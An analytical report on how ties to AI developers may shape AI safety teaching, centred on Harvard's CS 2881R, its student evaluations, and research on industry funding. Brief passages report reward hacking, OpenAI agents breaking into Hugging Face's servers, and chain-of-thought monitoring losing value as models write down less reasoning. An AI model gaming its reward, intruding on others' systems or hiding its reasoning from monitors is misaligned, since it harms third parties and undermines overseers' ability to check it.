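In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 35 students gave the course a mean overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Of the 65 enrolled students, 44 responded to the evaluation, although most questions drew fewer answers. The readings also scored above the department's average, while feedback on students' work scored slightly below it. Many of the written comments praised the guest lecturers.

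Two results are more relevant to independence. Of the 29 students who answered a question about controversial topics, 27 agreed that they felt comfortable expressing their views, 20 of them strongly. The course also seems to have influenced students' plans for future study or work. Asked whether it had, 18 of 32 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", and only one chose "not at all". Several wrote that they now wanted to work on AI safety, but the question did not ask what kind of employer they had in mind.

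The students' opinions about AI did not all move in the same direction. One student now considered AI safety the world's most important problem, while another had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI". A third had always doubted that AI would take over in the short term, and was glad that Barak held a similar view. This comment could mean that Barak was persuasive, or that students who already agreed with him were more likely to enrol.

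The sharpest criticism was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student who wrote this thought much of the work was speculative and full of problems, and wanted the whole class to argue about it and to question the guests far more. The same student objected that Barak had put almost every session on YouTube, saying this would keep discussions from becoming too controversial. Similar wording recurs under several questions, so these complaints probably came from one person.

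Another comment gave an example, saying that Barak had repeatedly mentioned people who criticise AI's effects on the climate, with whom he partly disagreed, but had never held a class discussion about the subject. If this is accurate, students heard his opinion of these critics on a subject that matters commercially to OpenAI, without a proper chance to test it.

Some other students seem to have shared part of this criticism. Rinberg ran a second anonymous survey, which 21 of 69 students answered, and used ChatGPT to summarise the responses. According to the summary, there was a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims in AI safety research. Only a small percentage of students objected to recording. Without the individual answers, it is impossible to say how many wanted more challenge, and some of them had presumably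 also filled in Harvard's form.

Both surveys are compatible with a class in which students felt free to speak but had few chances to argue with the speakers. Harvard's form covered only how comfortable students felt speaking. The complaint about recording is also hard to resolve. Public videos allow outsiders to check the teaching for bias, but a student who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to attack an Anthropic researcher's work on camera. Barak had promised to honour external speakers' requests not to record their talks, but the course page had no equivalent offer for students.

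### What the evaluation cannot show

The first limitation is that these students had chosen a course by an OpenAI employee and then competed for a place in it. In *Introduction* (2025), the student notes on the first lecture, Jay, Natalia and Atticus explained why they had enrolled. Jay, who helped run Harvard's AI safety student group, gave Barak's industry expertise as one reason. Students who saw that expertise as a disqualification could have taken another course, and their opinions would not appear in the results.

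Non-response makes the numbers even less certain. The 27 students who felt comfortable were 93% of those who answered that question but only 42% of the class. The 36 who did not answer may have felt just as comfortable, or they may have had little interest in the course by December.

Harvard also had no similar course taught by a similar professor without a second job like Barak's, so the effect of that job can't be isolated. The department's mean of 3.99 comes from computer science courses of all kinds, many of them without famous visitors or $500 project budgets. Comparing CS 2881R with that mean indicates that the course was popular, but doesn't show whether it was balanced.

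In Harvard's official evaluation, students answered questions about workload, assignments, open-mindedness, career plans and their views on AI, but none about whether Barak's work for OpenAI had affected his teaching. He had said that he would learn from the students how well he had handled this conflict of interest. Because the evaluation did not directly prompt them to tell him, the absence of complaints about OpenAI in particular is weaker evidence than it seems that he handled it well.

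Asking students directly would have helped only up to a point, because they can report that a speaker dodged a question or that a discussion ended too soon, but can seldom tell what the reading list left out. To find those gaps, someone who already knows the subject would have to compare the syllabus and recordings with what a well-informed outsider would have taught.

### The 2026 course

Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. He appears to have kept both jobs, since he noted in another post that year that his opinions did not represent OpenAI or Harvard. Barak's (2026) collection of public notes covers the first six lectures, up to 8 October, and suggests a more varied group of guests.

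Carlini returned to speak about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers, shared a session on recursive self-improvement with Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. Two Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, taught the session on economics, which OpenAI's chief economist had taught the year before. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, spoke about grading and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted.

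Barak's list does not give the speakers' current employers, but if Carlini was still at Anthropic and Schulman still at an AI company, two of these six guests worked for companies that build advanced models. In 2025 the schedule named three guests for the first six sessions, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. The numbers are small and the rest of the 2026 term could look different, but the change suggests that the earlier mix was partly due to habit and convenience. Kokotajlo's invitation is especially significant because he is one of OpenAI's best-known critics, and an instructor who wanted to protect the company could easily have left him out.

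It is unclear whether Barak made these changes because of the students' comments. He still recorded lectures, and at least three of the first six have public videos. The critics had mainly asked for more time for students to question the guests, and the lecture titles don't show whether that happened.

Other universities may soon copy the course. Rinberg wrote his account partly as a guide for them, and he thinks a similar course could work well without famous speakers. Under his post, some readers debated whether closeness to OpenAI would make such courses not critical enough of recursive self-improvement. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving invited faculty and graduate students interested in running their own version to get in touch, and said the foundation might help with administrative costs. Instructors who accepted could teach Barak's course without working at OpenAI, but they would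 have a tie to a funder whose main donors invested in Anthropic.

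## How could ties to a developer change what students are taught?

Barak found OpenAI's speakers easier to get and its research easier to explain, so the tie affected how he planned his Harvard course, though no public record suggests that the company told him what to teach. A company can influence a course in several such ways, most of which require no bad faith. They are worth separating because some are easier to document than others. Anyone with access to a contract can read its clauses, but a favour that biases a lecturer's judgment may leave no record. Most of the evidence below comes from medicine and from research on social media, and very little from teaching.

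### Contract terms

A developer could influence teaching most directly through a gift agreement, the contract that sets the conditions of a donation to a university. The developer could ask for the right to approve the lecturer, see slides in advance or end its support if it dislikes the course. The company might never need to use such a right, because a lecturer who knows about it can drop a contentious session before anyone objects.

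A developer might let students on a university course test its model but forbid tests of the model's most dangerous abilities. No such terms for an AI safety course have come to light, and the nearest documented cases are in research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration in which Meta gave academics rare access to data about its platforms but had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". In another collaboration, Meta is giving four laboratories data about teenage users but bars them from requesting the specific content those teenagers saw, so the laboratories cannot detect harm that comes from particular kinds of post.

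Direct control is the easiest mechanism to detect, because the company's rights would be written in the agreement. Emails about a disputed speaker or a revised reading list would show whether the company had used those rights.

### Gifts and favours

People tend to feel that they should return a favour, even a small one they did not ask for. Healthy Skepticism, an organisation critical of drug marketing, cites social science research that this obligation affects behaviour "whether or not the recipient is conscious of it". It adds that a drug company also chooses how a doctor returns the favour, because the only thing the doctor can easily do for the company is support its products. *All Gifts Large and Small* (Katz, Caplan and Merz, 2003) argued that even gifts of negligible value can have this effect, and therefore criticised guidelines that prohibited large gifts to doctors but allowed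 pens and coffee.

Jason Dana and George Loewenstein described a related bias in a 2003 paper on gifts to physicians, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argued that people who stand to gain from a conclusion tend to weigh the evidence in its favour without meaning to, and then sincerely believe they were objective. Unlike gratitude, this bias depends on what someone hopes to gain and can begin before any gift arrives. If Dana and Loewenstein are right, an instructor can honestly report that free computing credits had no effect on a course and still be mistaken.

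The medical argument about gifts and prescribing probably applies less strongly to lecturers. Credits often go to students, and the recipient of a pooled fund such as the Alignment Project owes little to any one company. Lecturers also have no obvious equivalent of a prescription with which to return a favor. They might do so only slightly, by explaining Anthropic's safety policy in the company's own terms and then spending an extra ten minutes on the flaws in OpenAI's.

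Researchers could test for reciprocity by recording an instructor's lectures before and after a gift and asking people who do not know the donor's identity to rate how critically the instructor treats each company. If reciprocity affects teaching, criticism of the donor should soften after the gift while criticism of its rivals stays the same.

### Access to models, data and speakers

An instructor who can get something only from a developer has a reason not to offend it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how this dependence developed in social media research. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, and X ended affordable access to its data for academics. Researchers who still have official access may hesitate to publish work using data they collected in other ways, for fear of losing that access. A lecturer who relies on one company's free credits could face a smaller version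 of the same problem whenever the credits come up for renewal.

Limited access can also narrow a subject, even when no one is afraid of the developer. Social media companies gave outsiders some data about users but few tools for examining the platforms' algorithms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that researchers therefore concentrated on how users behave, which may have shifted blame away from the platforms' design. Similarly, students who can only type prompts into a commercial chatbot can learn a good deal about people who misuse it, but much less about the choices its developer made in training.

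To detect this mechanism, researchers would look for course changes that follow changes in access. If an instructor drops a session critical of the developer shortly before the credits are due for renewal, fear of losing them is a plausible explanation. If the topics follow whichever tools are free that year, the instructor is more likely choosing them for convenience.

### Confidentiality and fear of dismissal

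Scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish their work. Those who teach have to observe the same limits in class. Former employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he said he had given up equity to be able to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

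Employees who are unsure what their company will punish may be afraid to discuss even subjects that are already public. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how this uncertainty can arise. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, OpenAI says its investigation found that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denies that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

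The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. The other two recall different explanations, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she had opened by mistake and reported within minutes.

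*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, gives background on OpenAI's firing of three researchers. OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. Its security staff found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an app the company had not approved. OpenAI says this was not the only reason for the firings. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and the outside researcher denies leaking any to the press.

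Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is true. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had fired people for raising concerns would have strong incentives not to admit it, so its reassurances can't settle the matter. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Before the firings, OpenAI's staff could be blunt in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

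These dismissals concerned employees' dealings with outsiders, and neither side has mentioned a lecture or a course. But students are outsiders too, so an OpenAI employee who teaches them has to guess which remarks the company might regard as mishandling sensitive information.

Confidentiality and fear should lead lecturers to avoid different topics. A lecturer bound only by confidentiality can still discuss published criticism of the developer, such as METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. If a lecturer discussed such criticism before joining a developer, avoided it while employed there and returned to it after leaving, fear would be a more likely explanation than confidentiality.

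### Students' hopes of being hired

Students may hold back criticism even when the instructor does not. Someone who hopes to work for a guest lecturer's company might ask a polite question about the results instead of challenging the company's plans, and choose a final project to appeal to its recruiters. The rest of the class then hears less criticism. Instructors may gradually adapt too, if students favour courses that seem to lead to jobs.

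Some Harvard students wanted to challenge guests more, which is consistent with this mechanism, but a shortage of time would explain it equally well. Cutting formal ties would not remove the incentive, because students at universities with no company money want many of the same jobs, although regular visits from possible employers may strengthen it. Ambition could also encourage criticism, since safety teams need people who can find flaws in others' work.

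An instructor could easily test whether students censor themselves by asking each of them for a question before a guest lecture, with a random half submitting anonymously. If they do, the anonymous questions should be more critical, and the difference should be largest for guests from the companies where students most want to work.

### Selection effects

One reader of *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* was less worried about moderately concerned people teaching AI safety than about very concerned people never getting the opportunity. The concern is about a selection effect, in which the choice of whom to support biases the group as a whole even though no individual changes their mind. Bravo and Elliott's *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility* likewise distinguishes this kind of influence on a research community from bias in individual studies.

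*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, a 2017 paper by the philosophers Holman and Bruner, takes its main example from heart medicine. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, and in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress it would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks.

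Drug companies mainly funded researchers who used the quicker method. With generous funding, these researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on regulators' advisory panels. The companies also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how American regulators should evaluate the drugs. Winkle initially had industry funding too, but companies cancelled his contracts after he identified a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous tests. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

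Yet in 1978, before he worked with industry, Morganroth had recommended much the same methods as he did in 1986. The companies had chosen him because he already held those views, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed them.

To address the objection that funding must have swayed these researchers unconsciously, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers whose beliefs money cannot affect. The simulated researchers compare withholding a drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, with giving it, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, they run trials of whichever option they think is better. They then use their own results and those of their contacts to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence).

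The researchers use different methods, so the same drug can look better to one than to another. The simulation draws each researcher's apparent success rates from a normal distribution centred on the true rates. In one set of runs, industry funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to succeed more than 48% of the time. The funding has no conditions and pays for extra trials.

Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of one of those who remain. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials. Suppose the 19 remaining researchers run 75 trials each, giving each about a 5% chance of training the newcomer. If industry pays for 100 more trials by one of them, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%. Over many rounds, this spreads the methods that industry likes.

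Industry funding made the simulated community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger payments had a larger effect. It had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because industry then had nobody to favour. Public funding made the bias worse when it went to the most productive researchers. For example, a researcher who could run 70 trials alone would miss a public funder's threshold of 75, but 20 extra trials paid for by industry would qualify them for public money too. Public funding improved the community's accuracy only when the funder ignored the trials that industry had paid for. A university that hires the AI safety lecturer with the most publications might similarly reinforce a company's earlier choice of whom to fund without knowing it.

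In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) objected that real companies do not know in advance how favourable each researcher's results will be. They simulated 100 scientists and a company that had to learn by trial and error whom to keep funding. The company could still pull the community towards the wrong answer, but it needed a more varied community to do so when they added another funder that chose scientists at random. Both simulations show how selective funding could bias a field of honest researchers, but they cannot measure how much this has happened in practice.

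The same process could affect teaching. Imagine 40 academics who could teach AI safety. Half, the "continue" group, think developers can achieve safety while development goes on. The other half, the "slow" group, think development should slow down. Each academic has a 20% chance of offering a course, which rises to 60% with outside support, perhaps because the money pays for teaching assistants and computing.

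Without support, the expected number of courses is four in each group (20 × 0.2). If developers support ten academics in the "continue" group, its expected number rises to eight, with six from the supported academics (10 × 0.6) and two from the others (10 × 0.2). The "slow" group's expected number stays at four.

| Academics with support | Expected "continue" courses | Expected "slow" courses |
|---|---|---|
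| None | 4 | 4 |
| Ten "continue" | 8 | 4 |
| Five "continue" and five "slow" | 6 | 6 |
| Ten "continue" and ten "slow" | 8 | 8 |

The "slow" share of courses falls from a half to a third, though nobody changed their mind and no "slow" course disappeared. Students also gain four courses overall. But if each department has room for only one AI safety course, supported courses may displace others, which would increase the imbalance. Judging by the table, balance seems to depend more on who receives the money than on how much there is. Supporting five academics in each group costs the same as supporting ten in the "continue" group and does not shift the balance.

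The example assumes developers would favour the "continue" group, which is not certain. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Barak. But the statement does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, and one signatory at Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

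A more realistic dividing line might be whether anyone should build these systems at all. Academics who think nobody should may refuse a developer's money, which would produce the same imbalance even if the company rejected no applicants.

Checking instructors one at a time would miss a selection effect, because each could show, as Morganroth could, that their views had not changed. To detect the effect, researchers would need a list of everyone who sought support and a record of what they had published beforehand. If successful applicants already viewed developers more favourably than unsuccessful ones did, and kept those views afterwards, selection would explain the difference better than persuasion. Finding academics who never applied would require a survey of the whole field.

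### The case for developer involvement

Developers' employees know about unpublished practices and often learn before outsiders that a published method is losing its value. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak, who had not yet joined OpenAI, co-led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They argued that this monitoring gave people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI has since made a change of this kind. A lecturer who relied on the 2025 paper might have taught students to trust a safeguard that was already weakening.

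An OpenAI employee could not have described the new design to a class, because the company's investigators were trying to protect that kind of secret. But an insider can often tell students which published methods deserve less confidence, or which problems are worth their time, without disclosing anything confidential. An outsider may need months to learn the same from papers, and some failed experiments are never published. Courses without such guidance risk training students to examine systems that developers no longer build.

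Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, severe critics of industry influence, do not want a complete separation. Collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise obtain and helps their ideas reach products. Some courses may also not exist without company support. For students, a course with a disclosed conflict of interest may well be better than no course, particularly if it teaches them to replicate developers' results.

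Some insiders are openly alarmed about AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of Barak's guests in 2025, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Students are unlikely to hear a starker warning from a professor with no company ties. But Gao was not defying his employer by supporting the statement. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing AI development and that Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need to be able to slow it. It would be better evidence of independence if a lecturer were willing to repeat a criticism that the company rejects.

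Academics with ties to a developer can also bring safety concerns into the company. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company set up to track catastrophic risks from its models. Few academics outside OpenAI could have had as much influence over how it assessed those risks. But OpenAI could take that influence away, and in July 2024 it removed him from the role and reassigned him to work on AI reasoning, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

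Outsiders would usually need a company's internal records to confirm that an academic had changed one of its decisions. The benefit to students is easier to test. Universities could take students from courses with and without lecturers employed by developers and give them the same exam on current safety methods and their known failures. If these lecturers improve teaching as much as supporters believe, their students should do better on both parts, including questions about failures at the lecturer's own company.

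## Has company money changed what AI researchers study and conclude?

No university appears to have run such a comparison, so most of the evidence on company influence in AI comes from research papers. Published studies show that company ties are common and that company-funded work differs in some ways from other work, mostly in how often people cite it and, in social media research, in its topics. They do not show that the money caused these differences.

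### How common the ties are

The best-known count of professors with company funding is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) used professors' websites and published CVs to check which tenure-track research faculty in computer science at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Of the 267 professors, 149 had published enough about their funding to be classified, and 77 of those (52%) had received company money.

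Abdalla and Abdalla's figure for AI ethics is the most relevant to AI safety. They could trace the funding of 33 professors who had recently written at least one AI ethics paper, and 19 of them (58%) had received company money. Another 16 had too little information online. The true share of all 49 would be 39% if none of those 16 had company money and 71% if all of them did.

The share was also 58% among all professors working on AI (48 of 83), which suggests that companies were funding AI research in general and had not singled out ethicists. Counting student fellowships and past jobs raises the figure for ethics professors to 32 of 33, but that measure counts a professor who once spent a summer at Google the same as one whose laboratory depends on the company. It would also count Mohamed Abdalla, who disclosed a past internship at Google, as having a tie.

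The pair also found that ten of the 17 commentaries they checked on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a financial tie to one of the companies. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) overstate this result in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, describing it as 59% of papers on such topics in "top AI journals".

Newer studies have much larger samples but use cruder measures. For *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) collected 58,687 papers on language processing, the branch of AI behind chatbots, and recorded whether each author's employer was a company. About 28% of the papers had at least one company author. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. The share was about twice as high at EMNLP, a leading conference, as at workshops.

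Bosten and Kleinberg count a paper as a conflict of interest if an author works for a company, whatever the paper's subject. Their count would include a Google engineer's paper on Finnish grammar but leave out a paper on Google's chatbot by a professor with a Google grant and no Google job. Their figures show how closely companies and universities work together, but not how many authors stood to gain from a particular result.

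Readers often cannot see these ties. The association behind the language-processing conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Journals that do require it get incomplete disclosure, at least in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, published with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere in the text.

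The 49% figure is probably too low, because public records captured only 14% of the years in which the journals' academic editors had company funding listed on their CVs. About a fifth of the 1,210 authors had ties to companies, but they wrote or co-wrote half the papers.

### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with public health experts. They set up a research council that had spent over $130 million on outside research by 1986. Lawyers usually decided what to fund. They refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on other causes, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical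 schools the council had supported.

Some of this resembles what technology companies have done in public. They too responded to criticism by funding research on the harms of their own products and citing it as a sign of good faith. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg promised Congress that "independent academics" would study the abuse of social media in elections.

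The comparison is much weaker on motive, which is what made the tobacco case so damning. The cigarette makers privately accepted that smoking caused cancer, and their lawyers kept money away from research that might confirm it. The public learned this only because lawsuits forced the companies to release their files. As Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, no lawsuit has forced technology companies to release their files on research funding, so they could show similar behaviour but not similar motives.

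The closest parallel so far is a dispute at Meta, though it concerns the company's internal research rather than its grants to universities. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount in their 2025 article on industry influence. Meta says any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

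Frontier AI developers also admit more than cigarette makers did. Tobacco companies denied the main danger of their product, whereas leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. A developer that talks openly about catastrophe gains little from research denying the danger. It might gain more from research suggesting that its own methods can control that danger, a bias that is harder to detect.

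Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for strong evidence before governments regulate AI resemble the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. One article making such a demand had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that it did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Readers should have been told about these affiliations, but they do not show why the five wanted more evidence. The other 12 authors, for whom Casper and colleagues list no such affiliation, made the same argument.

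### Whether company-funded work is different

Gnewuch and Ruas used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who had funded each one. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data. Authors sometimes forget to thank a funder, so the real share was probably higher.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index divided by papers | Average age of works cited |
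|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% | 5.03 years |

The medians show a large gap in citations. The paper's headline result, that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited compared with 4% and 2% in the other two groups, is less reliable because it divides each group's h5-index by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers had at least 570 citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. This method favours small groups, and the company-funded group was by far the smallest.

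Gnewuch and Ruas also concluded that company-funded research was more insular and more focused on recent work. Company-funded papers cited one another slightly more than average, but this tendency was stronger in the other two groups. Company-funded papers also cited works that were on average only about three months newer than those cited by unfunded papers.

Company-funded papers may be cited more partly because companies fund researchers who are already prominent and would have been widely cited anyway. Companies also build popular tools such as PyTorch, a programming library from Meta, and thousands of researchers cite the paper that introduced it because they used it. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, which would account for less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% they state.

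In AI research as a whole, company-funded and unfunded papers seem to cover similar topics. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers and 72% of those in unfunded ones. Companies' own researchers also seem to neglect much the same areas as academics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that high-risk areas such as medicine and misinformation made up 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones.

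The clearest difference in topic is in social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) grouped the 295 papers into five subjects. Company ties were unusually common in research on how misinformation spreads, much of which tested how people share false headlines. They were rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal harm from a platform's design. The other three subjects, including mental health, had about as many company ties as expected.

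None of these studies compares what company-funded and independent researchers concluded about the same question, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues give individual examples in their 2025 article. Meta's researchers once reported a benefit to users' well-being using a lenient statistical standard. They counted a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time. In a later collaboration between Meta and academics, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% after people stopped using the platform. The probability of chance alone producing an effect at least that strong was 1.5%, or 7.6% after correcting for the number of effects tested. The researchers judged the result not significant, although it would have met the 10% standard used for the well-being benefit.

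Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a pattern of stricter tests for harms than for benefits. But the correction for multiple tests is well justified, because a study that tests many effects will find some by chance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose their examples to support an argument, so the examples can show how a company might influence results but not how often it happens.

### Whether the money caused the difference

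If company-funded researchers study different topics from other researchers, the companies may have changed their researchers' priorities or chosen people who already had those priorities. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing each researcher's papers from before and after joining a company, and have released data that would help. This would better test whether company ties change researchers, but it would miss the selection effect that Holman and Bruner described.

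Another approach is to ask researchers what limits their work. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants, such as experiments on emotional reliance on chatbots. Most wanted to do more of this research. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) as the biggest obstacles, well above harm to their careers (0.9).

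In the interviews, one researcher estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had lost a grant for a roughly $300,000 study of people working with AI. A doctoral student was disguising an interest in social questions as ordinary AI research to satisfy a technically minded adviser.

Bo and colleagues argue that funders make the imbalance worse by advertising grants for technical topics, which discourages researchers from writing other proposals. Their examples are OpenAI's Superalignment grants and the Alignment Project. This is their interpretation rather than something the interviewees reported. However, one participant who reviews grant applications had seen funders become more open to social research.

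It is also hard to blame company money in particular, because one of the examples, the Alignment Project, is a government programme that companies only partly fund. Technical studies are cheaper and quicker, so researchers might prefer them whoever was paying. The sample is also limited, since Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and most of the interviewees already had some experience of research with people.

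### Facebook's ethics institute in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. Facebook's director of applied machine learning, Quiñonero Candela (2019), announced the gift in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. The German article *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* called it successful marketing by a company that wanted to win back trust.

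Christoph Lütge, the business ethicist who was to lead the institute, defended its independence in Times Higher Education's *Facebook funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He said its written agreement with Facebook left it "entirely free" to choose its research, and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. He also planned to hire doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts instead of creating permanent professorships, which would give the institute less need for a second grant and less reason to avoid antagonising Facebook. However, Facebook intended to give "an industry perspective on research proposals", according to Biometric Update's *Facebook and Technical University of Munich launch institute for ethics*.

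Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government how the university would protect the institute's independence. The science ministry replied that a funder must have no influence on the content of research, and that this was guaranteed. But the ministry did not have the text of the contract and relied on the university's assurance that Facebook had set no conditions (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019).

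When the institute opened in October 2019, AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) described Facebook's donation, then put at €6.5 million, as "not subject to any conditions or expectations". But an investigation by the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that Facebook had reserved the right to withhold each year's funding if it disliked the institute's personnel.

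Such a clause would have given Facebook some power over who worked at the institute, even if Lütge was free to choose the topics. It would also have weakened his argument about temporary contracts, because the institute would have had to satisfy Facebook every year to receive the rest of the first grant. There appears to be no public evidence that Facebook used the clause, or that the institute softened its research to avoid trouble.

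TUM's 2019 announcement is still on the institute's website, but it is unclear whether Facebook, now Meta, renewed its support after five years. No one seems to have compared the institute's publications with those of similar centres that had no company money. The case is therefore much better evidence that a university can describe a gift incompletely than that the gift changed anyone's conclusions.

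### From research to teaching

Even if company money were shown to have changed research, its effect on teaching would remain uncertain. It could be weaker, because lecturers teach mostly other people's work, and a professor with a Google grant to make models faster could still give a fair account of their dangers. It could also be stronger, because other experts usually don't review lectures as they review papers for journals and conferences.

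Company money could also influence courses whose lecturers have no ties to AI companies. An instructor who looks for widely cited papers will tend to pick company-funded ones. And if few researchers can afford to study how people become dependent on chatbots, instructors will have fewer good papers on the subject to assign.

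## What happened when other industries paid for teaching?

Medicine comes closest to a direct test of whether industry ties affect students, because researchers have studied how doctors who trained under different rules behaved years later. In economics and energy, the evidence is mostly about what donors asked universities to teach or whom they wanted to hire.

### A lecture on cholesterol drugs

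In March 2009 the New York Times described a first-year pharmacology class at Harvard Medical School in which the professor promoted the benefits of cholesterol drugs and seemed to belittle a student who asked about side effects. Another student, Matt Zerden, found online that the professor was a paid consultant to ten drug companies, five of which made cholesterol treatments. He told his classmates, and by the time of the article more than 200 students and sympathetic staff wanted to limit industry's influence at the school.

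Harvard was already under pressure over its links with drug companies. News broke in the summer of 2008 that a Harvard professor, the child psychiatrist Joseph Biederman, had taken more than $1.6 million in payments without fully disclosing them, according to Boston Magazine's *Bitter Pills*. That October a few students protested and left a petition at the office of the dean, who was out of town.

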